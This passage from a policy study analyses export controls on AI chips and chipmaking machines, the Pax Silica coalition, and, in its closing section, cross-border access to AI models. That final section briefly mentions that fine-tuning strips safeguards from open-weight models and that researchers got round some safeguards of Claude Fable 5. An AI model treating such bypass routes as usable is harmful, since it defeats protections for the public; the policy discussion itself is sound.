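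| Etching, deposition and inspection machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | Most |

According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, the wider supply chain has more than 50 points where one region controls over 65% of the world market. In the first section's worked example, a coalition with 90% of sales still had to worry about outsiders who could expand production. Here, the outsider most likely to do so is China, the buyer itself.

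Chipmaking machines are easier to control than chips. ASML ships a few hundred lithography machines a year, the largest of them the size of a bus, and its engineers usually install them. Nvidia's chips are made in the millions and pass through several companies before anyone uses them.

### Washington acts first

The United States had already persuaded the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China. On 7 October 2022, it went much further by restricting exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines. *Washington's Multilateral Export Control Impasse* (Vaughan and Feng, 2022) noted a week later that the new rules also limited what American citizens and permanent residents could do for China's chip industry. 6do.world's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* calls the machines the linchpin of the policy, because nearly every Chinese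 chip factory used American ones.

The chip rules covered only chips that combined high processing power with a fast connection to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connection and kept selling. CSIS (2025) quotes the Bureau of Industry and Security's later judgment that the modified chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 the bureau rewrote the thresholds to cover many more chips. It also began requiring licences for chipmaking machines bound for 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

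The machine rules had a different problem. ASML and Tokyo Electron could still make many of the sales that American firms had to refuse, because Washington had imposed the rules without its allies' agreement. The Diplomat's *Why US Semiconductor Export Controls Backfire* (2024) describes a months-long struggle to persuade those allies afterwards.

Officials from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in late January 2023 but, like CoCom's founders in 1949, published nothing. Outsiders have had to infer its content from the national rules that followed. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for its more advanced immersion machines and some other tools that September. Neither rule named China, which probably made the deal easier to defend in Beijing.

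The Dutch used national law because the EU route is slow and because, as CEPA's *Export Controls* notes, member states regard export controls as a national security matter for them to decide.

### Older machines, servicing and parts

The three governments had closed the biggest gap but had not adopted the same controls. According to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, some older immersion machines in effect needed no Dutch licence until September 2024, about twenty months after the deal. Chinese firms used the time to stockpile them.

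They could then use multi-patterning to make better chips than the machines were designed for. A factory splits one dense pattern into two or more sparser ones and prints them one after another on the same layer. Each extra pass takes time and has to line up almost perfectly with the previous one, so the chips cost more and a larger share of them fail. But a buyer that cares more about supply than profit may accept the higher cost and failure rate.

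Governments cannot recall the machines in the stockpile, but they can restrict servicing. Lithography machines need spare parts, software updates and frequent adjustment, often by the manufacturer's engineers. Members of Congress complain that Dutch and Japanese firms can still service equipment in Chinese factories where American firms are barred from doing so.

If China cannot buy a finished etching machine, a Chinese toolmaker can try to build one with imported components such as pumps, valves and control systems. Controlling only finished machines might help that toolmaker by removing its foreign competitors.

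The controls also differ in which buyers they cover. Some apply to a whole country, while others apply only to named companies or to factories that make advanced chips. The narrower controls let allied firms keep selling to factories that make chips for cars and refrigerators, but they depend on knowing who will use the machine. McGuire (2025) told Congress that controls on named companies cannot keep pace with China's rapid construction and complicated corporate structures.

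### Three tiers of countries

In January 2025, during its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to regulate access to AI chips worldwide through its AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers.

1. *Close partners.* Eighteen countries and territories, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely.
2. *Most of the world.* About 120 countries faced a default limit equivalent to roughly 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips each through 2027. Approved companies could exceed it if they met security requirements, and small orders did not count.
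3. *Arms-embargoed countries.* China, Russia and about twenty others remained largely cut off.

The rule also required a licence for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies had 120 days from the rule's publication to prepare for most of its requirements, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

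The Diffusion Rule's tiers could have given governments a strong reason to align their own controls with Washington's, but Washington decided itself which tier each country was in. The rule offered no simple test for moving up, unlike the American licence exception for countries with matching controls. Ten EU members were in the top tier, while the other seventeen, including Poland and Portugal, were in the middle tier, as were Israel and Switzerland.

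In May 2025, days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and from American partners. The administration did not issue the promised replacement, and the bureau formally rescinded most of the rule only in November 2026.

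For those eighteen months the rule was still on the books, but officials had promised not to enforce it. Quartz (2026) reported that this may have let Chinese AI companies buy advanced processors, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 the bureau issued guidance that sales to such subsidiaries had required a licence since 2023 (Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). The bureau may be right, but if American exporters misread the rule, foreign governments can hardly have based matching policies on it.

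### Washington permits sales to China

In December 2025 the Trump administration authorised sales of the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation behind Blackwell, to approved Chinese customers. The US government would receive a quarter of the revenue. Before that, the best Nvidia chip China could legally buy was the much weaker H20.

A rule of 15 January 2026 put the decision into regulations. Officials now review applications to export chips of this class case by case instead of presuming refusal. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, an exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply, send the chips to an independent tester in the United States, and show that it has checked the buyer and guarded against remote use.

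The Elcano Royal Institute describes the thinking behind such sales as a "moving gap": Nvidia sells China its previous generation of chips and uses the income to develop the next, so China always stays behind. The argument has some merit, because an AI company that can buy H200s has less reason to support a Chinese chipmaker. But the institute regards the decision mainly as a concession to Nvidia. It also doubts that the chips would make Chinese firms dependent on Nvidia's software, since those firms already design their systems to run on several suppliers' chips.

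The sales have been small so far. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

### When the leader relaxes first

The Netherlands and Japan adopted controls at Washington's request to stop China from making advanced chips. They had enforced those controls for more than two years when Washington approved the sale of one such chip, the H200, to China.

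A government might reasonably sell H200 chips to China and withhold lithography machines, because China cannot use an H200 to make another, whereas a lithography machine can help to produce chips for decades. But this division favours the United States, which collects the revenue from chips while Dutch and Japanese firms give up much of the revenue from machines. CoCom's members made a similar complaint about American exceptions in the 1970s.

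South Korea had another reason to feel badly treated. Samsung and SK Hynix run factories in China, and for years they had standing permission to bring in American equipment. That permission has expired and they now depend on annual licences, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the data centre company Introl. This made an ally's firms less certain that they could supply their Chinese plants, around the time Chinese firms became eligible for better American chips.

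Washington has also traded controls for concessions. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on listed Chinese companies to the subsidiaries they own. Within six weeks it suspended that extension for one year, and in return China suspended new export controls on rare earths (Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*). Allies benefited too, since the Chinese controls applied worldwide. But the deal also showed them that Washington might negotiate over a control only a month after calling it essential to security. If the Dutch government angers China by adopting a new control, it cannot be sure that the American version will still exist in a year.

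The allies have nonetheless kept their controls. The Dutch and Japanese licence requirements stayed in force, and since November 2025 the EU has added chip and chipmaking entries to its common list. Dropping the licence requirements would have meant changing the law, and the Dutch and Japanese governments have security concerns of their own. American inconsistency seems to have had more effect on their willingness to accept further controls, which Congress now wants.

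### Data centres abroad

A Chinese company can rent a chip in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore and use it over the internet. *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill meant to close this gap in export controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its own rule in November 2026. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as aligning controls on remote use with those on physical shipments, and attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

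The rule took effect on 19 November. It applies when an exporter knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies, or those of certain other countries, more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the rule also covers much smaller projects.

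An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings, because the bureau counts together data centres that are networked to work as one. The rule also covers later changes of use. Suppose a firm in Thailand buys 2,000 H200s for local customers and a year later wants to transfer them to a data centre that will rent half to a Chinese AI company. The transfer requires a licence, even if nobody planned it when the chips left America. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

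The same rule introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. It exempts most sales to companies headquartered in the United States. Singapore was included even though it had joined the American-led Pax Silica less than a year earlier.

The rule does very little to build a coalition, since it does not call for foreign governments to pass matching laws or share information. A Malaysian operator has reason to comply because it will want more American chips, but only as long as it has no good alternative supplier. Morrison Foerster also considers some of the bureau's claims about past rentals to Chinese companies legally contestable.

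### Congress sets allies a deadline

While the administration was changing its chip policy, Congress took up controls on chipmaking machines. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), as drafted for introduction in March, would order American officials to begin talks immediately with allied supplier countries and give those countries 150 days to adopt matching controls. These would cover the most important chipmaking equipment throughout China, as well as exports and servicing for listed Chinese factories. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* names five companies whose factories the bill would cover, including Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

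If an ally misses the deadline, the administration would have to extend American controls to that ally's machines, using the foreign direct product rule and its authority over American components. A machine containing any American part could fall under American law. A firm that ignored the controls could be fined, have its assets seized or lose access to American technology, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains.

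The draft allows one extension of up to 90 days if the ally is taking concrete steps. If the ally adopts matching controls, Washington may lift its own but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its law. The act would expire after five years.

*It Takes More Than Two to Tango* compares the MATCH draft with the Battle Act of 1951. The important difference is that the President could waive the Battle Act's penalty in most cases, while officials under the MATCH draft could delay for three months and would then have to act. The deadline makes the threat more credible but removes the discretion that helped earlier administrations avoid a quarrel.

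Past cases of coercion suggest that the bill would work best where the ally already accepts its aim. The Dutch government accepts that some Chinese factories should not have advanced machines, so the case looks partly like Toshiba. But it has not accepted that Washington may set the terms for Dutch exports, and the cabinet has opposed the bill as an infringement of sovereignty. In that respect, the case looks more like the pipeline embargo.

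By July 2026, members of Congress had moved to attach the bill and two others to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include them. He had not previously signalled support for them (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

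Faisal summarises the negotiated package. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least eighteen months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act keeps the 150-day deadline, but negotiators replaced its complete ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission. Congress had not voted on the final text by 4 December.

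### How much gets through

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, though some private estimates were several times higher. If the 140,000 and 200,000 figures are roughly right, smugglers brought in about 70 percent as many chips in 2024 as Huawei could make in 2025, and many of the smuggled chips were better.

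Nvidia used to play down chip smuggling. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). He accepted that some were going to China, though he did not say how many, and maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

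Huang blamed the supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud companies. Each sale gives someone a chance to misstate the final destination. Nvidia began to suspect one customer, the Singapore firm Megaspeed, when it refused to let Nvidia's staff inspect servers still in their boxes. Nvidia stopped supplying it. American investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which the company denies. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that one Republican senator is demanding letters that would show what the Commerce Department had told Nvidia about Megaspeed.

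Nvidia has since said it will require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for American audits. This could help with honest customers who resell carelessly, but a determined smuggler would presumably try to disable the software.

Remote use is harder to measure because it may have been legal and nobody had to report it. The two problems also need different remedies, because location tracking can show that a server has moved from Singapore to Shenzhen but not that a customer in Shenzhen is using a server in Singapore.

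Whether China appears to be catching up depends on what one measures. The Elcano Royal Institute writes that Washington once aimed to keep China four to five years behind in chips, and that the margin is now six to eighteen months. But Introl cites data suggesting that the controls have widened the gap in total AI compute. Both could be true, since a country might make a few chips close to the frontier but be unable to make them in large numbers.

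A lack of chipmaking machines is probably the main reason for that shortage. The MATCH draft defines its most important category as equipment that China and other countries of concern do not produce in high volume at a quality close to the market leader's. In March 2026, that category included immersion lithography machines and several kinds of etching and deposition equipment. China is doing much better with ordinary chips. *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* projects that China will overtake Taiwan by 2027 as the largest producer of the chips used in cars and appliances.

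### What the allies stand to lose

The financial case against tighter controls is strongest for ASML. China supplied about 33% of its revenue in 2025, according to LatestLY's *US Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan MATCH Act To Tighten Semiconductor Equipment Exports*, and the company expects about 20% in 2026. If total revenue stayed the same, sales to China would fall by about 40%. Part of the drop may only reflect the end of stockpiling. Toolmakers spend much of their income on research, so a lasting loss of sales could slow development of the machines that the coalition's advantage depends on.

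Countries that join the controls also risk retaliation from China. China refines almost 90% of the world's rare earths, and it restricted exports of gallium and germanium in the same summer that the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect. In April 2026 it issued regulations that allow it to forbid companies operating in China from obeying foreign extraterritorial rules it considers unjustified. If China applied them to American export controls, ASML could have to break either American or Chinese law.

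Industry's third argument is that controls help Chinese competitors. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* contends that Chinese factories no longer trust American firms to keep supplying them, so they now avoid American machines and turn to toolmakers in China and third countries. American companies then lose money they would have spent on research.

Part of that argument supports closer coordination. If American firms lose sales to Japanese or Dutch ones, matching controls in Japan and the Netherlands would remove the disadvantage. Only the losses to Chinese toolmakers are evidence against the controls themselves, and these are hard to attribute to the controls because Beijing had set targets for replacing foreign chips years before 2022. Another study from the same think tank, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, argues that the debate about toolmakers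 too often ignores real-world data.

Supporters of tighter alignment also point out that Chinese firms stockpiled older Dutch machines in 2023 and 2024, so they evidently did not think domestic ones were good enough. Just Security argues that full alignment would protect allied companies from China's new regulations. If the Netherlands imposed the controls itself, Washington would not need to apply its law abroad, and Beijing would have no extraterritorial rule to object to. This is legally correct, but China could still retaliate against a purely Dutch control by withholding minerals.

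Vaughan and Feng predicted in 2022 that allies' trade with China would keep any new coalition from matching CoCom's breadth or severity. They have been right about breadth, but the record on severity is more mixed because three countries restricted some of the industry's most valuable machines. The argument that Chinese firms will replace restricted machines with their own is probably strong for simpler tools, which they can already make, and weak for advanced lithography. A coalition that concentrated on advanced lithography would give up less revenue and provoke fewer disputes, though Chinese factories would keep more ways to expand.

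### Scoring the arrangement

Judged by the five tests of hardening, the controls on machines do better than the controls on chips.

| Test | Machines | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Regular procedure | No public schedule, chair or secretariat | None; Washington decides |
| List kept up to date | National lists overlap and governments revise them separately | American thresholds, revised often |
| National law behind it | Yes, in all three countries | Mainly American law, with EU entries added since November 2025 |
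| Cost for breaking ranks | Slight; the MATCH Act would raise it | Loss of American chips |
| Survival of a change of leader | Yes, so far | Poor; policy changed sharply after 2025 |

Every country in the 2023 understanding has since changed leaders. In September 2024, a new Dutch government that had not negotiated the deal extended the controls. That is reasonable evidence of durability for an arrangement with no public text.

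The lack of a regular procedure has hurt coordination. With a standing committee, the three governments might have noticed the stockpiling of older machines sooner, and Washington would at least have had a place to consult its allies before it approved H200 exports. For now, the usual way to propose a new control is through a bilateral visit or a bill in Congress.

According to McGuire's testimony, the main partners of the United States have faced little penalty for failing to match its controls on chipmaking machines because it has exempted them from its extraterritorial rules. He proposed suspending the exemption until their controls fully match. A similar exemption worked well in the coalition against Russia, but it depended on matching controls from the beginning. Taking away an exemption that allies already have is likely to cause more resentment.

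Taiwan is a partial exception to this informality. Its Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States obliges it to write the foreign direct product rule into its export controls in exchange for better access to the American market. No earlier control coalition had a binding trade commitment of this kind. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence, and the Netherlands could not easily sign a similar agreement by itself because it negotiates trade through the EU.

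## From a declaration to working groups: Pax Silica

The controls on chips and chipmaking machines still lack a standing committee, but since December 2025 the US State Department has been building a wider coalition, Pax Silica, to secure everything that goes into AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads it, compared it to the G7 at its launch, according to BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*. In November 2026, ten of its members agreed on a plan for working groups, so the coalition may be starting to become more formal.

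### Counting the members

Seven governments signed the founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies central to global AI* names them as the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The declaration is not legally binding.

Published membership figures differ, even for the first day. BowerGroupAsia reports that Israel attended without signing, while the Elcano Royal Institute counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as founders. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing signing with attending. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* lists Dutch and Emirati representatives at the event, along with guests from Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* counts eleven signatories,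 probably including governments that joined in the following months.

*Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, gives the most consistent figures, with seven signatories at the launch and 25 by August 2026. Other sources cover the steps in between.

| Date | Signatories | New since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | 7 | The founders |
| February 2026 | At least 10 | Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India |
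| Before the June summit | 15 | Finland, Greece, Norway, the Philippines, Sweden |
| August 2026 | 25 | The EU, Kazakhstan and eight others |

The figure of 15 comes from the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure*, which names 14 existing members and omits the United States. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports ten new signatories in the week of the June summit, bringing the total to 25. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports nine, perhaps because one signed on a different day. The Commission signed for the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, so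 his count probably differs from the timeline only by including Taiwan.

At the June summit, 35 governments also signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement favoring policies that promote growth over strict regulation of AI. Some of the 35 don't belong to Pax Silica, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of the coalition's size.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group took sixteen years to grow from seven members to 26. Pax Silica grew almost as much in about six months, but a government could join without changing its laws or giving up any sales.

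### The letter telling partners to choose

In July 2026 China launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of critical minerals, joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they could not join both.

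The draft, as reported by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post, describes signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment that a country cannot combine with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It adds, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft does not mention China, but an American official told Reuters that a country that also joined the Chinese body would lose its place in the American coalition.

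The draft had no date, and Reuters could not find out when the department would send it or whether officials would change it first. Four days later, bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (2026) still described the administration as preparing to act. It remains unclear whether the department sent the letter.

Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, the governments most directly concerned, both reacted coolly, bne IntelliNews (2026) reported on 26 August. Uzbekistan had signed up to the Chinese body but also wanted closer cooperation with the United States. In early September, Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026) still treated it as an open question whether Kazakhstan could side with both the United States and China. Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported that the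 Chinese body had meanwhile grown from 29 members to 38.

Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, sees the letter as an attempt to compensate for the framework not being binding. If so, it was an odd approach, because the letter's test would have been what else members had joined, whereas the older regimes judge members by what they export. Kazakhstan could leave the Chinese body and still let controlled chips through to China, or stay and stop every shipment.

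The threat was also weak against Kazakhstan. Washington wants Kazakh minerals to depend less on Chinese ones, and expelling Kazakhstan would work against that aim. A country with fewer minerals and a greater need for American chips would have more reason to worry.

### What ten governments signed in San Francisco

In remarks published by the Hudson Institute in early 2026, Helberg said the coalition would work on membership, policy and projects, and would later form working groups that used each partner's expertise. Membership grew quickly, but the working groups were still only a proposal in November.

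On 15 November, at the Pax Silica Founders Retreat, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) summarises the text from the State Department's press release. The signatories agreed on a common way to identify two kinds of asset that need protection.

- *Sensitive technologies* include goods, software, materials and know-how. A technology qualifies if a hostile actor that stole it or obtained it illicitly could gain a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage.
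- *Critical infrastructure* includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that manage them. Here the concern is disruption, hostile control, or exposure of the data that passes through.

They also proposed five working groups, which would cover policies that encourage innovation, AI adoption across the economy, supply chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. The groups on supply chains and on security seem the most likely to discuss export controls. The groups on innovation and adoption would work on spreading AI rather than controlling it.

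The signatories described unauthorised technology transfers as a danger to all of them, but they agreed to respond by enforcing their national policies more strongly, so a government that doesn't require a licence for a technology has nothing to enforce. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration creates no automatic tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like obligations, and that any specific measure depends on later decisions by the participants.

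Suppose a licensing officer in Seoul receives an application to export a machine for testing memory chips. For turboexpanders, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list gives a temperature range that an officer can check against the equipment's specifications. The San Francisco text describes only the harm a transfer might cause, and that description could fit almost anything in a chip factory or almost nothing. The officer would keep using South Korea's existing list. If the security group turned the definition into measurable thresholds, the declaration would start to affect export controls.

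The ten signatories were the seven founders plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India, which had all joined by February. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, gives the same list. Britain was the only European signatory. Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission did not sign, and on 25 November Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still referred to the United States and nine others. The meeting was for founders, so these three may have been absent because they were not invited rather than because they refused to sign.

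Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed the declaration. A group that wanted to control the main bottlenecks in AI hardware would need the Netherlands for its lithography machines and Taiwan for its processors.

### Money announced and money spent

On 26 March 2026, the State Department announced it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. It hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. But Congress has to provide the aid money. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much, if any, Congress had approved or the department had spent.

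The department's other main project is the Silicon Highway, a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama. Helberg presented it at the June summit, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). Earlier in the year, the war with Iran had stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks, and Helberg had cited it as a warning about how easily an enemy can attack ports and sea routes.

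The system would compare a shipment's manifest with its customs declaration and shipping records. It would use cryptography to verify the shipment and AI to estimate the risk that something was wrong. Cargo that qualified would get faster processing, while inspectors concentrated on the rest. Customs officers would still make decisions under national law.

The department invited applications on 12 August and closed them eight days later. It cited funding of up to $50 million for the pilot in Panama and a possible expansion to other countries, but the public listing gave the estimated total funding as $0. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won an award or started work, though it notes that not finding an award in public records doesn't prove there was none.

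The two projects' announced funding totals about $300 million, but no spending has been confirmed. Even the full amount would be small for a coalition of this size. Before adjustment for inflation, the Pax Silica Fund would equal about 4% of US aid to Western Europe in 1949, the year of CoCom's founding bargain. If the fund were split equally among the other 24 signatories, each would get roughly $10 million.

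The projects could still help hold the coalition together, because Washington can take away faster customs clearance or a share in an investment from a government that stops cooperating. The Silicon Highway might eventually help catch smuggled chips too, although the smuggling routes that worry American officials run through South-East Asia, far from Panama.

### The case for it and the case against

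The states that control chips and machines are vulnerable to Chinese retaliation, especially over minerals, and supporters of Pax Silica can rightly point out that none of the older regimes addresses this. If Australia, India and Kazakhstan could supply more of what China now refines, the Dutch and Japanese governments would have less to fear from tightening their controls. Pax Silica may therefore do more for export controls by reducing the harm China could do by retaliating than by adding any rule of its own. However, new mines and refineries take years to build, so little of this help will come soon.

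Bean lists the usual criticisms of Pax Silica, which are that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that its membership is inconsistent because it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still thinks it is the best-placed grouping of its kind. The weakest criticism is that it is non-binding, since its members could give its commitments legal force through national laws, as members of the older regimes do.

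The lack of focus is a more serious problem. Indian newspapers treated the initiative as a semiconductor club when India joined, and some observers expected its members to use their chokepoints against outsiders. The Carnegie Endowment points out that the State Department had always presented it as more about AI than chips. A group that deals with ports, power grids, minerals and AI adoption will find it hard to bring the right officials together, because a customs expert and an energy planner have little to negotiate with each other. CoCom's specialists, by contrast, spent most of their time on one industrial list.

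The partners worry about Washington's role. The Emirati official Omran Sharaf told Axios that he wants trusted partners to help shape controls on technology "rather than having something that gets imposed" (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). A week after the Commission signed, an EU representative told Axios that the Union's legislation was "not up for negotiation". Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) describes partners as embracing the American plan while trying to become more technologically independent.

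They have reason to be cautious. The American chip rule that covers Singapore took effect four days after Singapore signed in San Francisco, so membership evidently gave the country neither an exemption nor much influence.

China's foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by repeating that AI is a common asset of humanity and that states should not form exclusive blocs. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that cutting China out of supply chains would raise costs, slow development and deprive foreign firms of a large market. Chinese observers quoted in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026) predicted that the August letter would fail.

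The argument about cost is valid but incomplete. A second supply chain is expensive when the first one works, but buyers may reasonably pay for a backup if their main supplier has already cut off exports in a dispute, as China has done with minerals. The argument about openness is less convincing because Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some leading Chinese models.

Opposition has also come from inside a member country. Tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against Pax Silica and a technology hub planned there, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026). The site would be about the size of 3,000 football fields, or roughly 16 square kilometres if these are American ones. Protesters had already gathered outside the US embassy in Manila in August. Export controls rarely provoke mass protests, because usually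 only the exporter and the buyer notice a refused licence. A coalition that builds things needs land and electricity, so it depends on local consent in a way that CoCom never did.

### How far it has hardened

By the five tests of hardening, Pax Silica is still mostly a plan.

| Test | Pax Silica in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular procedure | Two summits and a retreat in a year; five working groups proposed; no published decision rule |
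| List kept up to date | No list, only two broad definitions |
| National law behind it | None required; members enforce the laws they already have |
| Cost for breaking ranks | A threat of exclusion in a draft letter |
| Survival of a change of leader or threat | Untested |

This is a decent record for a coalition less than a year old. The nuclear suppliers took about three years to publish their guidelines. But they began with only seven governments and a narrow question about what conditions to attach to nuclear exports. Pax Silica has 25 signatories and has not yet decided what they must do, so any serious obligation will have to suit members as different as Japan and Kazakhstan, or apply only to some of them.

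The San Francisco meeting may have been a step towards that second option. Ten governments can agree on definitions more easily than 25, and the others could adopt the results later. The arrangement would work better for export controls if the inner group were the main producers rather than the first to sign.

The coalition also depends heavily on the administration that created it. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), political analyst Ian Bremmer calls the initiative "good" and "overdue", but doubts that governments should stake their future on Trump's policies when those policies might not last. His doubt applies most to promises of money and faster customs clearance, which a new administration could drop unilaterally. It would be harder for a new administration to undo a licensing rule that Japan or India had written into its own law, but Pax Silica has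 not produced any such rules so far.

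## Coordinating access to AI models across borders

Pax Silica deals mainly with the inputs to AI. But in June 2026 the United States cut foreign users off from two finished models, and its allies had no coalition with a procedure for deciding who should regain access. Older regimes offer limited guidance because models do not cross borders the way machines do.

### Why models are harder to control than machines

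A foreign user can get at a model in several ways, which leave the developer with very different amounts of control.

| How the user gets the model | What crosses the border | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Questions and answers | Watch for misuse, add safeguards, close the account |
| A private copy of the weights | One large file | Enforce a contract, if the holder can be found |
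| Published weights | A file that anyone can copy | Almost nothing |

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. It fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit office connection can send it abroad in a little over two hours. ASML's lithography machines are the size of a bus, which makes them much harder to smuggle.

When an engineer in Lisbon uses a model hosted in Virginia, nothing is shipped and no customs officer is involved, so the developer has to do the checking. The developer can refuse a suspicious request, but it often knows only a customer's email address and payment card, not their nationality.

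Once a model's weights are published, nobody is left to check who gets access to it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of such "open-weight" models, points out that developers cannot recall them after release. Users can also get round the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model, or training it a little further on new examples.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme.

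The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. An American official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed.

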